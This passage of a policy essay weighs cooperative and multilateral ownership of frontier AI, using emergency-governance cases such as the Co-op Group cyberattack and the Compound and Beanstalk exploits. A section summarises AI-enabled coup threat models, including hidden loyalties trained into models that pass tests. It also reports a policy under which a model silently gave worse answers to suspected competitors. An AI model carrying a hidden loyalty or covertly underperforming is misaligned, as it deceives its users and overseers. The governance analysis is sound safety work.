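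A partnership would let these countries share the cost of training while each ran the finished model on its own computers. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay by the same group on the OECD's AI site, compares this to writing a book together and printing copies separately. No member could cut off another's service, but each copy of the weights would be another target for thieves.

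Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, this includes people who have moved to American labs and might not want to leave. In the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the United States had almost 1.1 million. Five European data centres planned for 2027 would each add more than 100,000 specialised chips, but American companies are also expanding. American companies sell most of the advanced chips that the partnership would need, and the American government could restrict those sales.

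The blueprint projects that one leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, not counting staff. It acknowledges that a partnership would need many experiments and repeated runs, but expresses hope that better methods would let it spend less than American labs. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is sceptical of cheaper routes. In *The Moonshot*, he argues that middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier, and that any plan for independence that avoids competing on proven methods is "sovereignty theatre". He still wants allied democracies to try. In an interview with Reed, he put the cost at about $500 billion over four years. If ten countries shared it equally, each would pay $12.5 billion a year.

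Under the Oxford proposal, member governments would oversee appointed managers who can act quickly, but the founders would settle the details, including the voting rule. This avoids an early argument but postpones the hardest question, which is how to divide the votes. If countries voted by contribution, two or three rich ones might dominate, but if each had one vote, the countries paying most of the bill could be outvoted on how to spend the money.

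*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project that could start smaller. Joshua Tan co-founded Metagov, the nonprofit that sponsors the Inference Cooperative. The proposal is named after the aircraft maker that France, Germany, Britain and Spain built up to compete with American manufacturers. Each country specialised in certain parts, such as wings in Britain and fuselages in Germany. In AI, national labs and companies would train base models together, and each would then adapt them to its own language and market.

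Tan and colleagues recommend starting with four labs instead of 20 and improving existing open models before attempting a $2 billion frontier model. They think a team of ten could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing. Taylor and Tan report in *AI Multilateralism* that a cross-border trial has already shown the approach is feasible. But a successful trial with borrowed models can't show whether governments would keep paying once the cost reached billions of dollars.

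Tan and colleagues consider a cooperative like the early Visa, the card network that banks once owned together. They also suggest an Airbus-style merger or a loose federation. They warn that governments may favour their own companies, and recommend avoiding permanent national quotas and having a plan to close the project if it fails. Intelsat handled this pressure by choosing the best bid and considering nationality only when bids were equally good. That rule would be harder to apply to AI labs, because a government that had paid for a lab might not accept a smaller role for it.

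| | Intelsat for AGI | Oxford blueprint | Airbus for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | The United States and eight allies at first | Countries other than the United States and China | Labs and companies from middle powers |
| Voting | By equity, with 52% for the United States | For the founders to decide | Depends on the structure they choose |
| Rival frontier models | Banned without permission | Allowed | Allowed |
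| Weights | Encrypted and divided among founders | For the founders to decide | Each national body runs its own adapted version |

A 2025 Taipei Times column on the Airbus idea proposes that the joint lab release its base models as open source. Any country could then use them without joining or paying, which would spread access much further than limiting it to members. But countries might wait for others to pay, and nobody could recall a dangerous model after its release. The Oxford paper predicts that security agencies will oppose the free release of the most capable models, so a project that depended on publishing its weights might have to build less capable ones.

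Both partnerships would disperse control more than MacAskill's proposal would, because they would add a competitor to the American and Chinese labs without banning any lab. They would do less to slow a race between labs, and might speed it up. In all three proposals, the members would be governments or bodies that governments support. The models' users would have a say only through national politics, as telephone customers did at Intelsat.

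## Emergency decisions at the Co-op Group and at Compound

MacAskill's plan for an international AI project would give national leaders emergency switches. A cooperative would have to decide who in the organization could use one, and whether they had to ask the members first. Britain's Co-op Group, a customer-owned retailer, contained a cyberattack in April 2025 without first asking its members. Compound, a lending system whose owners vote on changes to its software, needed nine days in 2021 to correct a fault that was giving away tens of millions of dollars.

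### The attack on the Co-op Group

The Co-op Group runs food shops and funeral homes and sells insurance and legal services. Its technology chief, Rob Elsey, and its general counsel, Dominic Kendal-Ward, described a cyberattack on the group to members of parliament in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On Friday 25 April, someone impersonating an employee answered enough security questions to get that person's account reset. About an hour later, the intruders started using the account in ways the network didn't allow. Automatic defences restricted the account within minutes and alerted the security team, who spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts.

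By Sunday the team had cut off remote access, which stopped some staff from working from home, and had called in investigators already under contract. The following Thursday they found software inside the network trying to contact the attackers' website, probably to download ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. They blocked the connection, but that part of the network was contacting about 4,000 websites a minute, and nobody could be sure the defences recognised every dangerous one. By Friday 2 May the team had shut off all communication there. They rebuilt about 40 key machines and restored service after about 14 days.

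Elsey and Kendal-Ward said the shutdown kept the ransomware out, and that the Group never paid or spoke to the attackers. But depots had to take orders on paper, and the legal business stopped accepting new clients. Independent cooperatives that buy through the Group also suffered, although they were not attacked themselves. The BBC's *Co-op says cyber-attack cost it £206m in lost sales*, which covers the first half of the year, reports that the attackers took the personal data of all 6.5 million members. Co-op (2026) later put the full-year cost at £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit. The Group had chosen not to insure specifically against such an attack.

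The Group's managers could shut systems down without a vote because they already had the authority to do so. This is delegated emergency authority, meaning power that members give to named officers in advance so that they can act at once and answer for it afterwards. The board had also rehearsed this scenario and knew who would do what. Kendal-Ward thought the most useful preparation was agreeing how to make decisions under pressure, since nobody could predict which systems would fail. The BBC says the Group played the attack down at first. The Group told its members on 2 May, a week after the break-in, when it had established that the attackers had copied their data.

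### Marks and Spencer in the same weeks

Marks and Spencer (M&S), an investor-owned retailer, suffered a similar attack that month. Its chairman, Archie Norman, gave evidence to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee on the same morning. Intruders got in on 17 April, also through impersonation. M&S noticed them on the afternoon of Saturday 19 April, its crisis team met at 10pm, and it told the public the following Tuesday. Like the Co-op Group, it shut down some of its own systems.

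M&S estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before any insurance payments. It lost about £10 million in profit a week while its online shop was closed. In July it expected to still be rebuilding background systems in the autumn. M&S (2026) reported an adjusted profit of £671.4 million for the year, down from £881.1 million.

The cooperative therefore noticed its intruders sooner and lost less money, but its ownership does not deserve the credit. The attackers reached it eight days after they entered M&S, and by then its managers knew from the news that M&S was in trouble, though Elsey said he had no details of the attack. The Co-op Group also kept its online shop and payment systems on separate parts of its network. M&S's mixture of old and new systems was harder to divide, and it sold a third of its clothing and home goods online, so an outage there was especially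 expensive. Luck also mattered because, as Norman pointed out, an attacker had to succeed with only one of the 50,000 people who worked on M&S's systems.

Ownership might have contributed to some of these differences, for example if investors had been reluctant to pay for new systems. Norman blamed M&S's poor finances in earlier years, but a cooperative can have poor finances too. Weak governance brought the Co-op Group close to disaster in 2013. Two companies are too few to show whether ownership made a difference, and witnesses from both had reason to present their own response favourably.

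Managers at both companies shut down systems without consulting the owners, and both companies had run simulations beforehand. Norman was less impressed by the simulations than Elsey was, and said they were not nearly as intense as a real attack.

### Nine days at Compound

Compound runs on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and no single company controls. People deposit digital currency in Compound to earn interest, and others borrow it. Anyone who holds Compound's token, COMP, can vote on its rules, with one vote per token. The software then carries out whatever the voters approve.

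A change to Compound normally takes seven days, according to the *Compound TUSD Integration Issue Retrospective* by OpenZeppelin, a security firm that worked for Compound. Holders have two days to review a proposal and three days to vote. An approved change then waits another two days, so that depositors who dislike it can take their money out first. But in 2021 the delay also prevented voters from correcting a mistake they had made.

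| Date in 2021 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 September | An upgrade takes effect after a vote of 729,781 to 0, and a fault in it lets some users claim far too many reward tokens |
| Within hours | A token holder proposes switching off all rewards for the time being |
| 3 October | Compound's founder announces that another 202,472 tokens have become exposed |
| 6 October | The proposer withdraws the temporary measure, although it has won its vote |
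| 8 October | A proper correction takes effect |

On the first night, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had the controls to stop the payments and that at most 280,000 tokens, worth about $80 million, were at risk (The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021)). But more tokens kept flowing into the faulty pool, and by the following Monday BNN Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform's Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million* reported double that dollar amount.

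The final loss was smaller because some users returned tokens. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reported about 163,000 tokens returned, 130,000 unclaimed and 200,000 still missing. At that Monday's price of $316 each, the missing tokens were worth about $63 million. The tokens came from Compound's reward fund, so depositors kept their money.

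A faster vote might not have produced a better decision. Holders had approved the faulty upgrade without a single vote against it. The temporary measure would have broken other services that collected rewards for their customers. Tally, which makes voting software for organizations like Compound, reported that some holders thought keeping those services running was more important than saving the remaining tokens. Holders still passed the measure by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its proposer then dropped it.

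A small group of trusted people controlled Compound's emergency office, the Pause Guardian. An audit by OpenZeppelin (2019) lists four functions that the office could stop immediately, including new borrowing. Reward payments were not among them. If the fault had been in borrowing instead of reward payments, a few people could have stopped it that night without any change to Compound's owners or voting rules.

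Compound reacted much faster in November 2025. A digital currency that borrowers used as security had fallen to 86 cents, but Compound's software still valued it at $1.06, so people could borrow more than their security was worth. Compound suspended withdrawals and new loans in three markets before the voters' correction took effect, according to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*. It reopened two of them on 6 November, after the correction was in place. The two emergencies were different, but this time somebody could stop the activity while the voting process was still under way.

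### Beanstalk and the votes that money could buy

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value, had the fast procedure that Compound lacked. Holders of two-thirds of the votes could put an emergency change into effect after 24 hours. In April 2022 an attacker used this rule to drain Beanstalk's funds.

The attacker first submitted a proposal to send Beanstalk's money elsewhere and waited out the 24 hours. The attacker then took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction, so the lender needs no security. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, acquired roughly 80% of the votes, approved the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan, all in that one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept about $76 million of it, according to Halborn's *Explained*.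 Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) says the developers then shut off voting and paused the system, so some people could evidently act quickly, though not before the money was gone.

Beanstalk had given its emergency power to whoever held enough votes at a given moment. Compound's attackers in July 2024 were more patient. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traced 29 accounts that had bought tokens over four months. Two hostile proposals had already failed, so other holders probably expected the third to fail too. In the last 34 minutes of voting, the attackers cast 82% of all the votes in favour, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

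Pahari and colleagues also looked at ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. But one attack succeeded against a body whose veto holder did nothing. Of the 48 bodies in their own study, 15 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal.

Compound and Beanstalk are not cooperatives, because both count votes by token and anyone can buy tokens. In a cooperative with one vote per member, a billion-dollar loan would buy no extra votes, but an attacker could sign up false members. If a cooperative had ten million members and 5% of them voted, 500,001 false members could outvote them all, and at $5 each they would cost about $2.5 million. Identity checks and a waiting period before new members could vote would make this harder.

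### Who could switch off a dangerous model

These cases suggest that the speed of a response depends much more on which powers the owners have delegated in advance than on who the owners are. The customers who own the Co-op Group had let managers shut down its network. Compound's token holders had let a few people stop borrowing but not reward payments, and that gap cost them about $60 million. But delegation saves no time until somebody notices the problem, and M&S's managers lost two days even though they had all the authority they needed.

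Suppose monitors at an AI cooperative see on a Friday evening that several accounts are using its model to attack hospitals. The cooperative could divide the decisions like this:

| Time limit | Who decides | What they may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | Any two of five officers on call | Close accounts, switch off a function or suspend the whole model |
| Three days | The elected board, with advice from an independent expert | Confirm or narrow the suspension, or end it if it was a false alarm |
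| Several weeks | The members | Resume a model after a confirmed danger, release a new one, approve a larger training run or renew the emergency powers |

The number of officers who must agree strongly affects whether they can act in time. If each of the five has an 80% chance of answering within the hour, independently of the others, at least two will answer 99% of the time, but at least four will answer only 74% of the time. A low threshold also makes it easier for two careless or disloyal officers to interrupt the service, but the board could reverse that within days. Releasing the weights should require much wider agreement, because nobody can reverse a release once strangers have copied them.

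Suspending the model could also harm patients, because hospitals might be relying on it. The cooperative could keep an older model ready as a substitute, much as the Co-op Group's depots fell back on paper. If too few directors turned up for the board to meet in time, letting the suspension lapse could bring back a dangerous model, while continuing it indefinitely would give the officers more power than the members had intended. With a substitute running, the suspension could continue without cutting off the hospitals, and the bylaws could require a members' meeting if the board still hadn't acted after a week.

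A release or a larger training run can wait for a members' vote because delaying it mainly costs money. Members are less suited to checking a technical correction, as Compound's unanimous vote for a faulty upgrade showed. They could decide how much testing a corrected model must pass before it goes back into use, and leave the tests to specialists.

They may also have to vote without seeing every detail. In February 2022 OpenZeppelin was handling a flaw in a Compound market that held about $88 million. A proposal to fix it would have been public for seven days, long enough for a skilled attacker to find the flaw. OpenZeppelin instead went privately to the developers of the currency involved, who fixed the flaw at its source the same day. A cooperative that discovered a way around its model's safeguards would have the same problem. It could show the full evidence to the board and outside inspectors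 immediately, and to members after the danger had passed.

Officers also need the practical means to carry out a suspension. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 but could not enforce the decision. If a supplier ran the cooperative's computers, the contract would have to require it to follow the officers' orders within the hour. If every member held a copy of the weights, two officers could not suspend the model.

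Regular practice would reveal such problems, and it need not cost much. Compound's emergency group holds a drill every quarter, according to *Renewing the Community Multisig* (cylon and PGov, 2025). Seven of the group's members each receive $1,500 a month, or $157,500 in total over 15 months.

### When temporary powers are renewed

After the 2024 attack, Compound's voters also gave this group the power to cancel any proposal that had passed but not yet taken effect. Compound's *Add Proposal Guardian to Governor Bravo* (2024) set an expiry date after six months, so that the group could not use its veto to stay in place indefinitely. Compound's voters then kept extending the power:

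| Decision | New expiry date |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 17 February 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | 11 September 2025 |
| September 2025 | 12 September 2026 |
| February 2026 | 28 February 2030 |

There were reasonable arguments for a longer term. Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) records that the veto lapsed in February 2025 and that nobody proposed renewing it until 26 March. For more than five weeks, Compound had no protection against another hostile vote. The veto lapsed again that September. The Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) argued that an expiry date in 2030 would make protection more predictable.

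But the holders of the veto can also cancel a proposal to replace them. OpenZeppelin warned about this in its 2024 audit and suggested writing a maximum term, such as six months, into the code. The developers postponed that change because they wanted to get the veto in place quickly. Under the latest extension, token holders who lost confidence in the group might have to wait until 2030 to remove it, unless the group agreed to leave. There is no evidence that it has abused its position.

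ENS, which manages names for blockchain accounts, gave its security council a similar power to cancel proposals. The power was due to expire in July 2026, but ENS's *Renewal of the Security Council* recommended renewing it because the threat had not changed. An AI cooperative will also face lasting threats, so somebody will always have a good reason to renew its emergency powers, and an expiry date is weak protection by itself. In New York's Drivers Cooperative, the president and vice-president declared an emergency and extended their own terms by three years. An AI cooperative's members would also need to be able to replace the officers at any time, by a vote the officers couldn't block.

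Emergency officers may also receive more power than they need. Token holders of Arbitrum, a network connected to Ethereum, elect a 12-member security council. In April 2026 the council froze about 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, that hackers had stolen. Only a wider vote can release it. According to comments under Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), nine of the 12 members can change the network's core software. The council changed it briefly to move the money without the hackers' consent, and could in principle have moved anyone's money the same way. Most commenters approved of the freeze, but several asked the council to publish rules for when it may act.

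An AI cooperative could give its officers credentials that let them stop the model but not copy its weights, retrain it or open it to new users. It would also have to prevent them from repeatedly suspending the model for three days at a time, perhaps by requiring the board's consent for a second suspension on the same grounds.

Renewal votes are a weak check if few members take part, and turnout at most rural electric cooperatives was below 10%. A minimum turnout would stop a small group from renewing the powers unnoticed. But if too few members voted, the powers would lapse and nobody would have the authority to switch off the cooperative's model. It would be safer for a failed vote to end the current officers' terms but keep the office, with the board appointing replacements until members chose new ones.

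## Whether member ownership would reduce the concentration of power

AI could help a few people gain power over everyone else. A small group inside a developer could use its AI to seize political power, a few firms could come to dominate the economy, or a government could take over the technology. Member ownership would probably help most with economic dominance, because members could share the profits and vote on prices. It would help less with the other two dangers, because neither a determined insider nor a government has to win a members' vote.

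### Insiders who could use AI to seize power

Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work itself.

One worry is that AI systems could be loyal to a leader rather than to the law. If such systems replaced soldiers and civil servants, a president could give an illegal order and nobody would be in a position to refuse it. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass its tests and serve customers normally until it had a chance to act for that person. If developers used the model to help build its successors, they might inherit the loyalty. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A lab's newest internal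 model could be far ahead of anything its customers or its government had, and the people who directed it could set thousands of copies to work on hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

If ten million members owned the lab, they could replace its directors, demand to know which models it used internally, and refuse to let it supply armed forces. But these powers take weeks or months to use. An engineer who controlled the training data could train a hidden loyalty into a model between two annual meetings, and members couldn't vote to remove it if they didn't know about it.

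The safeguards that would stop insiders are mostly technical and managerial. A lab could require two people from different teams to approve any change to the training data, and keep logs that no executive can edit. It could let outside auditors search its models for hidden loyalties, and give independent safety researchers access to its strongest model as soon as its leaders have it. It could train its models to refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive, seize power illegally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such measures to existing companies and governments, and none requires a change of ownership.

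Ownership would matter more for how long the safeguards lasted. A company's founders can cancel an audit they introduced voluntarily. Members of a cooperative could write the audit into the bylaws, choose the auditor and require a large majority to change either. A law requiring audits would give a company's customers similar protection.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) points out that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the company's AI was powerful enough. Nobody designed cooperatives for this purpose either, and their boards have mostly supervised businesses such as dairies and electric utilities.

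MacAskill and Hadshar also give a calculation in favour of having several people in charge. If each of four national leaders has a 20% chance of wanting to turn an AI project into an autocracy, and all four would have to agree, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. The same reasoning would apply to four elected officers at a cooperative, but only if their ambitions were independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one faction elects all four, and a 20% chance that such a faction wants to take over. The total risk is then about 2.1%, about 13 times as high. Electing the officers in different years, or by different groups of members, would make it less likely that one faction elects all four.

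### A few firms dominating the economy

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, that competition already limits the labs' power. Training the best model is very expensive, but other developers can match it about six months later for much less, and they often release the result for free. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 DeepSeek trained a much better one for just over $5 million, excluding research costs. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, so rivals could match a $1 billion model for $125 million after two years. They also think having more users gives a lab little advantage, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

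They describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% of it as profit, because rivals would undercut any higher price. Customers would get nearly all the benefit. The four companies' combined profit would come to $50 a year for each of today's eight billion people, so a cooperative that paid its profits to users would have little to give them.

Goldstein and Salib therefore doubt that cooperative governance would help. The labs currently spend all their profits on research, so paying that money to users would slow innovation. Goldstein and Salib want the public to have more say over AI companies, but they aren't convinced that new forms of ownership would achieve this better than regulation and taxes.

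Their argument works better against sharing profits than against sharing control. Customers can switch to a rival's model six months later, but that doesn't help if the leading lab's insiders have used those six months to seize power. Labs can also make it harder for rivals to catch up. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy this year under which its model could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

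Scholz and Tortorici argue that without ownership, the public's demands have no force, and calls for transparency are polite suggestions that corporate directors can easily dismiss. Falling costs would also make ownership more affordable. If ten million people split the cost of repeating DeepSeek's $5 million training run, each would pay 50 cents. They would own an older model, but nobody could take it away by changing the terms of service.

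A cooperative can also increase economic concentration if its members are established firms. The Collective Intelligence Project admires the Associated Press, a news agency that American newspapers have owned together since the 19th century, because readers across the political spectrum trust it. But its bylaws let members obstruct the admission of competing newspapers until the US Supreme Court ruled against this in 1945. An AI cooperative of 100 banks and hospital groups could similarly refuse a new bank access to its model. A rule that it must admit any qualified applicant would help, as long as the existing members didn't decide who was qualified.

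### A government taking over the technology

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that after a takeover, the government could align the companies' models to democratic values instead of profits. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to intervene if a private company builds AGI first. They would rather have several democracies involved from the start than one government taking over in a hurry.

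Members' votes couldn't stop a government from taking over a cooperative, just as SWIFT's members couldn't keep sanctioned banks on their network. But ten million members could put political pressure on a democratic government, and members abroad could ask their own governments to object. A cooperative could also keep a working copy of its model in a second country, though this would make the model somewhat less secure.

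A ruling party might be able to control a cooperative without nationalising it. Jacobin's *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (2026) supports cooperatives but concedes that some of the largest, such as India's biggest cooperative federations, work as political machines or as extensions of conservative ruling blocs. If a party took control of an AI cooperative in this way, it could influence what millions of people read while the members still appeared to be in charge.

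### When 2.5% of the members decide

A turnout of 5% would not be unusual for a large electric cooperative. In a cooperative with ten million members, that turnout would let 250,001 people, just over 2.5% of the membership, decide for everyone. An organised group of 100,000 members who all vote the same way would need the support of just over 37.5% of the other 400,000 voters to win.

Low turnout in an AI cooperative could do harm because people who vote tend to have more at stake than those who don't. They might be staff, or companies that sell the cooperative computing power. If voters were instead a fair sample of the members, low turnout would do little harm, because half a million members chosen at random would almost always reach the same decision as all ten million.

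The usual remedies change how many people it takes to pass a proposal, and not always in the direction their supporters want:

| Voting rule, with 5% turnout in elections | Fewest people who can pass a proposal | Share of members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority of voters | 250,001 | 2.5% |
| Two-thirds majority of voters | 333,334 | 3.3% |
| Majority of 1,000 elected delegates | 501 delegates, whom 125,751 voters could elect | 1.3% |
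| Majority of 501 members chosen by lot | 251 | 0.003% |

Delegates would have time to study the issues, but they could make the turnout problem worse. If 1,000 delegates each represent 10,000 members, and 500 of those members vote, 251 votes are enough to win a seat in a two-way race. The 501 delegates needed for a majority could owe their seats to only 125,751 voters. Managers would also find it easier to win over 1,000 delegates with trips and committee posts than to persuade half a million voters.

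Requiring a two-thirds majority makes it harder for a faction to push through a change, but it also lets 166,667 voters, or 1.7% of members, block one. Blocking a sale of the model would be useful, but blocking the withdrawal of a harmful model would be dangerous.

Choosing an assembly by lot solves the sampling problem in principle. If 55% of all members favour a proposal, a random group of 501 will have a majority for it about 99% of the time. Paying each of them $200 a day for ten days would cost about $1 million, or 10 cents per member. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends bodies like this, and cites Belgium's permanent citizens' council as evidence that they can be effective and popular. But if only 5% of the people invited agree to serve, the cooperative will again be hearing from its keenest members, and organisers can't correct for enthusiasm as easily as for age or nationality.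 Whoever chooses the questions and the expert witnesses also has a lot of influence over what the assembly decides.

Separate classes of member could stop one interest group from controlling every decision. For example, a cooperative could give users, staff and data suppliers a third of the votes each, so that at least two groups had to support any change. But if 3,000 staff had as many votes as nine million users, one employee's vote would count as much as those of 3,000 users. The founders would also have to decide which groups deserved a class, and they might leave out non-users whom the model harmed.

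### How Visa stopped being a cooperative

Members can also vote to give up ownership altogether, as Visa's did. The card network began as BankAmericard, a Bank of America product. Visa's founder, Dee Hock, recognised that a shared credit card system wouldn't work if one bank owned it, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. He persuaded Bank of America to turn BankAmericard into a separate company owned by the banks that used it.

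In 2005 Visa said it would remain an association of its members. Within a year it announced plans to become a company and sell shares to the public, according to CU Times' *Visa unveils plans to restructure, go public* (2006). About 14,000 member shareholders could vote on the plan, although the trade news site insideARM reported that a few very large banks generally controlled the organisation. Visa completed the restructuring in October 2007 with what it called broad member approval (Visa, 2007).

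In March 2008 the new company offered 406 million shares at $44 each, or nearly $17.9 billion. Visa's *Final Prospectus* (2008) shows that the banks kept some shares, but these generally carried no votes. European banks kept their branch of Visa as a member association until they sold it to Visa Inc. in 2016.

Visa said it converted from a bank-owned network into a single company so that it could make decisions faster and compete better. Most analysts thought the real reason was the threat of lawsuits, according to American Banker's *Visa Takes Care Of Old Business*. Visa's American arm set aside $2.7 billion for legal costs in 2007. When competing banks own a network and agree on its fees, a court may treat this as collusion. Opponents in later litigation argued that Visa had hoped to escape this charge by becoming independent of the banks. Competing banks or hospitals that jointly owned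 an AI model and set its prices could face the same legal pressure to convert.

Members could also be tempted to sell. If ten million members had paid $1,000 each and a company offered $50 billion for their cooperative, each would receive $5,000. Turnout in that vote would probably be well above 5%, but many of the extra voters would want the cash.

An asset lock removes most of this temptation. Italian law, for example, requires many cooperatives that convert into ordinary companies to give their accumulated reserves to funds that support other cooperatives. Under such a lock, each member in the example would get back the original $1,000, and the other $40 billion would go to those funds. The cooperative could also require a large majority for any sale, or give an outside body a golden share with the power to veto one.

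Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes putting AI under purpose trusts like the one that owns Patagonia. Different trusts could pursue different aims, so no single public owner would control everything. A trust also has no members who could vote to sell. But its trustees would hold the power that members have in a cooperative, so this structure would protect the mission by giving ordinary people less control.

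Legal locks can also fail. The Collective Intelligence Project notes that the craft marketplace Etsy gave up its plan to become a public benefit corporation under pressure from investors. An AI cooperative with an asset lock could keep legal ownership of its model and still license it exclusively to one company for five years. The model might be obsolete by the end of the licence, so the members would in effect have sold it. The lock would have to cover long licences too, and even then it couldn't stop the staff from leaving to build a successor elsewhere.

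### One cooperative or several

If everyone joined a single cooperative, it would be a monopoly, like the project MacAskill proposes. Even if it were perfectly democratic, as many as 49% of its members could lose a vote and have no alternative to switch to.

Having several cooperatives would give people a choice, but the cooperatives might race one another. Suppose three of them each have a new model that needs six more months of safety tests. If one waits while the others release theirs, it could lose users and their fees. Its members might vote to release the model early, especially if some of them work there and fear for their jobs. The three boards could agree to wait together, and the cooperative principles encourage cooperatives to work with one another. But competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to hold back their products.

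Having several cooperatives also helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. One reader, replying to MacAskill and Hadshar, argued for spreading control so that the whole system could survive many failures at once. Three cooperatives that ran the same open model on one company's computers would have three boards, but a single fault or government order could affect them all.

Institutions may be able to share expensive equipment without making every decision together. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Schneider proposes that universities jointly own a service for running open models. Each campus could choose which models to offer and how to instruct them, so a university that wanted AI to tutor students wouldn't have to persuade one that wanted to restrict it. Member universities would elect the board, and students would choose representatives to sit on it. The service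 could start on rented servers and buy its own later. As at the Inference Cooperative, outside developers would still decide what went into the models.

Scholz and Tortorici want cooperatives to form federations that share infrastructure, with cities providing resources in return for stakes too small to give them control. They admit that cooperatives tend to shift decisions from members to managers as they grow, and they don't expect cooperatives alone to break the technology companies' power. The cooperative movement also has little experience of running large shared systems. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, bodies such as the International Cooperative Alliance exist mainly for representation and advocacy.

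### Data equity and public equity

Some reformers would give people shares in the existing labs instead of building new ones. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) proposes data equity for people whose work trained the models, and public equity for society as a whole. Anthropic's leaders considered a form of data equity in a 2021 internal memo that later became public through a lawsuit. The memo suggested treating a trained model as a kind of company in which data contributors held shares. No lab has done this, partly because a lab that paid for its data would be at a disadvantage against rivals that took theirs for free.

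RadicalxChange proposes letting writers, artists and other rights holders bargain together without breaking competition law, as American farmers have been able to do since 1922. If talks with a lab failed, an arbitrator would impose terms. Working out what every article or photograph contributed would be too expensive, but rough estimates might be good enough. Developers can roughly estimate the data's total value by measuring how much a model improves with more data. They also know what proportion came from each kind of source. If contributors earned $100 million in total and news articles made up 20% of the data, 200,000 journalists would share $20 million, or $100 each.

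Data equity would make it easier for data cooperatives to negotiate, but the shares wouldn't necessarily carry votes. Public equity wouldn't necessarily bring a proportional share of the votes either. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would transfer half the equity of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers to a public fund, which would pay every American a dividend. But at Anthropic, half of the class A shares would carry no more than about 25% of the general vote unless the law also changed the company's voting rules.

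RadicalxChange prefers a fund to giving people shares directly because when Russia gave every citizen shares in state enterprises in the 1990s, well-connected buyers soon acquired them cheaply. But Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, warn that a fund also risks capture, since the government would want to protect its investment and AI companies might expect to gain more from favourable policies than they lose in shares. They think governments could influence the companies more by building public AI models.

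RadicalxChange also describes a scheme that would affect who runs a model. A public trust would own the model and license it to an approved operator. The operator would name a price for the licence and pay a yearly fee based on it, but would have to give up the licence to any approved rival that paid that price. With a fee of 5%, an operator that named $10 billion would pay $500 million a year. If it named $4 billion, it would pay only $200 million, but could lose a licence it valued at $10 billion. Taiwan used self-declared prices for land from 1954 to 1977, though only the state could force a sale.

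The scheme would stop one company from keeping a model indefinitely, but the operator able to pay the most might be the one that exploited users most. RadicalxChange acknowledges this risk and would have the public decide democratically which uses to allow. The public's control would then come from setting those rules rather than from receiving a share of the fees.

Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion worried that people might stop objecting to how companies used AI if they earned money from owning it. Someone who receives $1,000 a year from a fund has a reason to oppose a safety rule that would cut the payment to $800. Members of a profitable AI cooperative would have the same reason, and they could vote the rule down.

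## Whether cooperative ownership would weaken security or accountability

If an AI cooperative's members vote down a safety rule to protect their income, or a thief copies its model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the cooperative. The risk of theft depends more on how many places store the model's weights than on how many people can vote. Preventing harm requires directors who understand what they are overseeing, while victims' ability to get compensation depends on liability law and the cooperative's finances.

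### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months. Even if the police catch the thief, they can't be sure they have found every copy. The copies are also cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimated that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, while training one cost roughly $80 million to $200 million. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute the altered model widely.

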